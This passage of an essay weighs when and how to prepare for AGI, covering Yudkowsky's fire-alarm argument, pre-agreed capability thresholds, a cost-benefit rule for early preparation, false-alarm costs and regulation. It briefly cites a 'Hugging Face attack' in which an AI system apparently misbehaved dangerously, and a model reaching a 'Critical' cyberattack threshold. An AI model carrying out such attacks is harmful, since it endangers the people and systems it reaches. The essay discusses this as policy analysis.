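| Any general panic will come from bad reasoning about trivial dangers, perhaps after a film | A real attack and faster progress prompted the warnings |

These expectations were about the last years before AGI, so we can't judge them yet if AGI is still far away. If it is close, he was right about the lack of agreement and mostly wrong about who would be worried and why.

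The warnings of 2026 are closer to the disputable signs Yudkowsky predicted than to what he called a fire alarm, because governments don't agree about what to do and experts' forecasts for AGI still differ by decades. The Hugging Face attack is also better evidence that AI can be dangerous than that AGI is near, since a system can misbehave badly without being able to do every job.

But Yudkowsky didn't foresee why people would hesitate. People in the smoke-filled room risk only embarrassment, and a shared signal is enough to get them out because each wants to leave if the others do. The heads of AI companies have already said publicly that they are worried, but a company that slows down alone may lose the race, and it may be tempted to keep going even if every rival agrees to slow down. Common knowledge of the danger doesn't remove that temptation, so companies would need a way to check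 on one another and a penalty for cheating.

### Thresholds written in advance

Yudkowsky suggests a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within a certain number of years can imagine that everyone on Earth shares that estimate and thinks a particular policy is right at that level of risk. If she would then be comfortable with the policy, her hesitation doesn't come from uncertainty about the date.

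He means this as an argument against waiting, but it also suggests a better way to wait, which is to agree now on a sign and on what to do when it appears. The sign doesn't have to show that AGI is near, just as a fire alarm doesn't have to be good evidence of a fire, so his doubts about milestones don't rule out an alarm built on purpose. In 2017, though, he complained that nobody had described one convincingly, and he expected any two proposals to contradict each other. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how AI companies could stop work together if one of them found a dangerous capability, notes that few people had asked what should happen after such a discovery.

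To be usable, a threshold must first be something people can measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure called perplexity for coordinating a slowdown, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*. Perplexity shows how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, then

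perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better one that gives each correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Companies could agree to limit how fast perplexity falls, since it is precise and they can measure it early in a model's development, before anyone uses the model. But the reasoning models of September 2024 improved largely through later training, so such a limit would probably have missed them.

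A threshold must also come early enough to leave time to respond. As a made-up example, suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete 160-hour tasks, and the length of task it can complete doubles every four months. Companies test their models every four months, and safeguards take a year to build. A model could cross the threshold just after a test, so the safeguards might not be ready until 16 months later, which is time for four doublings. The threshold should therefore be 160/2⁴, or ten hours. If abilities could jump suddenly, it should be lower still.

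OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. A safeguard that took a year to build would have been late even if work had started then. Reaching the threshold led OpenAI to limit Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but the company still began releasing a restricted version within days.

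The hardest requirement is that a threshold bind the people who wrote it, because a company under pressure can rewrite its own rule just when following it becomes a disadvantage. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first of its kind. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped this pledge in the policy's third version and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

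Anthropic did delay a model nine months later, but by choice, and outsiders can't easily check it. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The delay was probably real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the legal filing for its share sale, where a false statement would be risky. The company also promised to wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help make later ones more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

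Amodei says only a law can ensure every company complies. According to UA.News, he wants mandatory audits and a regulator that can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that an American law wouldn't be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

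Governments and companies can act together quickly when they already know what to do. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December, after recent advances in codebreaking, American security agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which uses codes designed to withstand future quantum computers. The American government had published standards for these codes in 2024, so a response already existed when the warning came.

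## Decide how much to prepare before the timing is known

The new codes were ready because cryptographers had begun work on them years before anyone could build a quantum computer able to break the old ones. Stuart Russell uses a story about aliens to argue for a similar head start on AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, according to Time's article *Stuart Russell*, a superior civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), which he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, contains an earlier version in which humanity answers, "OK, call us when you get here".

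In both versions, the aliens have announced that they are coming and roughly when, but we have had no such announcement about AGI.

A known date can also be a reason to wait. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell asking whether people who spotted an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would say it was too soon to worry. Russell thinks the answer depends partly on how long a defence would take to build. Work on a defence that takes forty years should start by 2029, but work on one that takes ten could wait until the 2050s. Nobody can count back from a known date for AGI, so every year of delay carries some risk.

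### The decision rule

Starting now pays when

(chance of arrival before a later start would be ready) × (share of the loss averted) × (size of the loss) > cost of preparing

As an invented example, take a breakthrough that has a 1% chance of arriving each year and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Full preparation takes ten years. The chance that the breakthrough arrives in that time is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If it does, people who have already begun will avert a tenth of the loss, and people who have waited will avert none. Starting now is therefore worth

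0.096 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 9.6 units

and anything that costs less is a good buy. But some early work will turn out to be useless. If only a quarter of it stays useful, starting now is worth 2.4 units, and a programme that costs 5 units no longer pays.

This calculation assumes that half-finished preparations help. If they are useless until complete, starting now is better than starting in ten years only if the breakthrough comes in the second decade, when only the early programme is finished. The chance of that is 0.9044 × 0.0956, or 8.6%. The last column of the table gives the same chance for other cases, with the later start always delayed by as long as the preparation takes.

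| Yearly chance of arrival | Years needed to prepare | Chance of arrival in that time | Gain if unfinished work helps | Gain if only finished work helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 20 | 18% | 18 | 15 |
| 5% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 24 |
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 64 | 23 |

When the yearly chance is low, doubling either the chance or the preparation time roughly doubles the gain. At 5% a year, a longer preparation time does not increase the figure in the last column, because the breakthrough will probably arrive before even the early programme is finished. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore prefer work that is useful before it is complete.

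People who disagree about dates can still agree on inexpensive measures. Davidson's simplest calculation gives AGI a 2.6% chance over the next decade, which would make the programme worth 2.6 units. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years, so the programme would be worth at least 20. Russell's cautious guess is around eighty years. If that is the average wait for a breakthrough with a constant yearly chance, the chance within a decade is 12%, and the programme would be worth 12 units. All three estimates would justify a programme that costs 2 units, but only Ord's would justify one that costs 15.

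The share of the loss that preparation would avert is the least supported number in the calculation. Forecasters can look for a base rate when they estimate the chance that AGI will arrive, but nobody has a record of how much preparing for it helps.

### Work on the wrong design

Russell wants AI researchers to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and instead build machines that infer what people want from how they behave. Hanson objects that this is a lot to ask when nobody knows even roughly how advanced AI will be organised. It might consist of many small services, each with little scope to act. He compares preparing for it now to preparing for nuclear weapons in 1500, and notes that engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing.

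Ord had made a similar point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), about dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He calls the problem nearsightedness: someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may learn that another kind mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared three years after his paper, so anyone doing such research in 2014 had to guess what design later AI would use.

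But Ord argued that other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Changing course sooner saves more effort, and people who train earlier can use their skills for longer. An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might eventually lead to a hundred hours of their work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also needs to start early because its steps have to happen in sequence. Ord was least sure about this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

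He guessed that early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much as later work. If so, the choice of what to do early could make a hundredfold difference, far more than most disagreements about dates. He makes an exception for specific research that has to come early, such as work to find out whether a danger is real or to persuade other academics to take it seriously.

Ord's advice also depended on having time. In 2014 he relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, but his own median for transformative AI is now 2038, twelve years away. Researchers can also now experiment on powerful systems, and if AGI grows out of these systems, Hanson's comparison with 1500 is much weaker than when he made it. But a good deal of today's specific work may still be wasted if AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, as about half the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought.

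### Other fears and tiny probabilities

This rule doesn't justify spending money on every frightening technology, because the probability of harm can be near zero however large the feared loss. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists could put the probability near zero because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years without doing any harm.

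The size of the feared loss therefore isn't enough to justify spending. Each claim also needs its own evidence of how likely it is. Governments with limited budgets should then rank measures by how much loss each one averts for its cost. They should also count against each measure any benefits that people would give up, such as medicines that would arrive later if the AI industry slowed down.

Very small probabilities cause a harder problem. Someone could claim, without any evidence, that a new fertiliser has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying a future worth a trillion units. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 units, about a hundred times the 9.6 in the AGI example.

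The usual reply is that the probabilities for AI aren't tiny. Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), cites a survey in which the typical AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, and gives his own estimate as 33%. This only partly answers the objection, because the rule also includes the share of the loss that preparation averts. Even if a disaster is quite likely, the chance that one more research grant prevents it may be tiny and impossible to measure. A sensible check is to count only the people alive today. If a measure is still justified, the argument doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny number by a trillion future lives.

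Those future lives may also count for less than they seem to. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that a high estimate of extinction risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. If the risk is one in six every century, humanity can expect to survive five more centuries on average after this one, compared with 99 if the risk is 1%. Pessimists therefore have less to gain from getting through this century, unless they think the danger will soon pass.

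### "Nobody knows" as an argument

Alexander wrote his post in reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody at the start of the printing press or the age of fossil fuels knew what was coming. Cowen called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

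Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy. People who commit it argue that because the situation is completely unpredictable, everything will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it would do, and they would not find that reassuring.

He then considers three better versions of Cowen's argument. The first is that the base rate is low, since none of a hundred major inventions has killed everyone. Alexander answers with a rival reference class, in which a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times and wiped it out every time. (This class is shaky, because those species evolved rather than being invented, and biologists don't know why most of the older ones died out.) The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%.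 But the outcomes needn't be equally likely, and listing more of them would lower the figure further. The third is that people should treat anything unproven as having no chance of happening. Against this, Alexander recalls doctors saying early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people.

Alexander's own rule for total ignorance, which gives a 50% chance to any statement you know nothing about, isn't much better. Under that rule, the chances of three mutually exclusive outcomes would add up to 150%. This is the same problem with dividing up the possibilities that he found in the argument about a hundred outcomes. He also doesn't answer Cowen's point that destruction is easier to describe than survival. A person who thinks about the future for long enough may grow more pessimistic just because disasters make simpler stories.

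A student commits the reverse fallacy by leaving medical school on the assumption that a breakthrough nobody can predict must be imminent. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI*, another reply to Cowen, pointed out that real uncertainty about AI's safety should temper both optimism and pessimism.

In the decision rule, Cowen's mistake amounts to setting the chance of arrival or the loss at zero, and the student's to setting the chance of early arrival near 100%. Someone who is unsure has to choose a probability between those extremes and defend it.

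### The cost of false alarms

If people prepare for a breakthrough and it doesn't arrive, they may ignore the next warning. In the first example, there is a 90.4% chance that nothing happens in ten years. If a false alarm would do 5 units of damage to credibility, the expected damage is 4.5 units, which reduces the 9.6 units gained by almost half. If it would do 11 units of damage, the programme does more harm than good.

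How much harm a warning does depends on what people say when they give it. In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns against naming a single year, because most listeners will think they can start complaining once it passes. He expects people to start complaining in 2027 about the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, which many news outlets reported as a precise prediction. Kokotajlo, one of those forecasters, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance that this will take more than 25 years.

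Listeners have less reason to dismiss a warning that gives a yearly chance, because one year without the event is almost no evidence against a forecast of 5% a year. Thirty such years in a row would give them a fair reason to doubt the forecast, since there would be only a 21% chance of that if it were right.

Successful preparation can make a real warning look like a false alarm. Before 2000, many computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. Programmers spent years correcting them, very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still call the "millennium bug" a foolish panic. Some of the money spent on repairs was probably wasted, since countries that spent much less also had few failures. But the faults were real, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs.

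Many preparations don't carry this risk, because they don't require anyone to issue a warning. A government that trains inspectors or repairs its computer systems loses no credibility if AGI takes forty years.

### Rules that are hard to change

Laws are riskier than training, because a law written too early may be wrong and still last for decades. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, proposed strict requirements for AI models whose training took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit, so the proposal would have covered systems that people were using without disaster. A legislature that adopted those limits would have had to keep amending them.

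Waiting makes a technology harder to change. Collingridge (1980) called this problem the dilemma of control in *The social control of technology*. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and those with an interest in keeping it then resist control.

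To control a risk, a government needs to know what the danger is and have the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act. It can acquire the knowledge and the means to act at different times. For example, it can hire engineers and give a regulator the power to inspect laboratories long before it knows what the inspectors should forbid.

Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that writers often cite Collingridge without engaging much with his work. Collingridge's remedy, which is more useful here than his dilemma, was to make decisions that people could easily reverse or correct, because he doubted that they would get much better at predicting a technology's effects on society. For AI, this favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and limits that a regulator can adjust.

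His remedy works only for mistakes that people survive. People can repeal a bad law after ten years but can't reverse an extinction, which is a reason to accept some early rules that turn out to be too strict. But even a temporary rule can be hard to undo safely. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He grants that computing power might pile up in the meantime and that many developers might wait just below the limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended.

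### Measures that survive a wrong date

A planner who doesn't trust her forecast can ask how well each measure would work if the forecast were wrong. The table compares three measures that cost 5 units each. The gains are invented.

| Measure | Gain if AGI arrives within five years | Gain if it comes later or never | Average gain at a 10% chance of early arrival | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
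| Repair insecure software | 15 | 8 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Create a legal power to halt dangerous training | 20 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 11 |
| Do emergency safety work on today's models | 30 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Software repairs are useful whenever the breakthrough comes, because ordinary criminals exploit the same faults that an AI might. The legal power keeps an option open and costs little until someone uses it. The emergency work is useful only if the breakthrough is near. It is the best of the three when the chance of early arrival is 40%, but at 10% it isn't worth its cost. The planner could fund the other two without knowing when the breakthrough will come, and should spend time on forecasting only when considering something like the emergency work.

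Other measures, such as writing a book, finishing a doctorate or founding a research field, take years, so they help only if the breakthrough is fairly distant. A book that needs about five years to have much effect still keeps 80% of its expected value if there is only a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives first, though Ord used to think the delay left him no time to write another. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes sooner.

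His examples are encouraging, but they are all successes. AI governance, for instance, was hardly a field when he met one of its founders ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. He doesn't mention fields that people tried and failed to start. The arithmetic about the book doesn't depend on these examples, though, and it is a good reason not to rule out every slow project because of a 20% chance of running out of time.

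People who expect slow change tend to favour general resilience. For dangers that nobody can yet describe, Hanson advises collecting general resources and waiting until we know more. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think AI will spread gradually, also recommend resilience over measures designed for superintelligence. Savings, skilled public servants and hospitals that can work without their computers would help in a pandemic or a war as well as in an AI disaster. General resources also leave less need to choose between competing fears, since one reserve can cover many dangers.

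Ord agrees that the difficulty of seeing far ahead matters least for money, influence and other general resources. He disagrees with Hanson about waiting because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are very close, when only crude, rushed responses will be possible. Money saved until then could pay for more engineers, but some work takes years no matter how many people do it.

Those years might matter, for example, for an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI, because each side would need a way to check that the other was complying. Ord told Wiblin that the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem when they agreed to reduce their nuclear bombers, and solved it by sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and pulling the pieces apart so that the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people come up with ideas like that only after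 working on a problem for a long time, and that many people who call an AI agreement impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.
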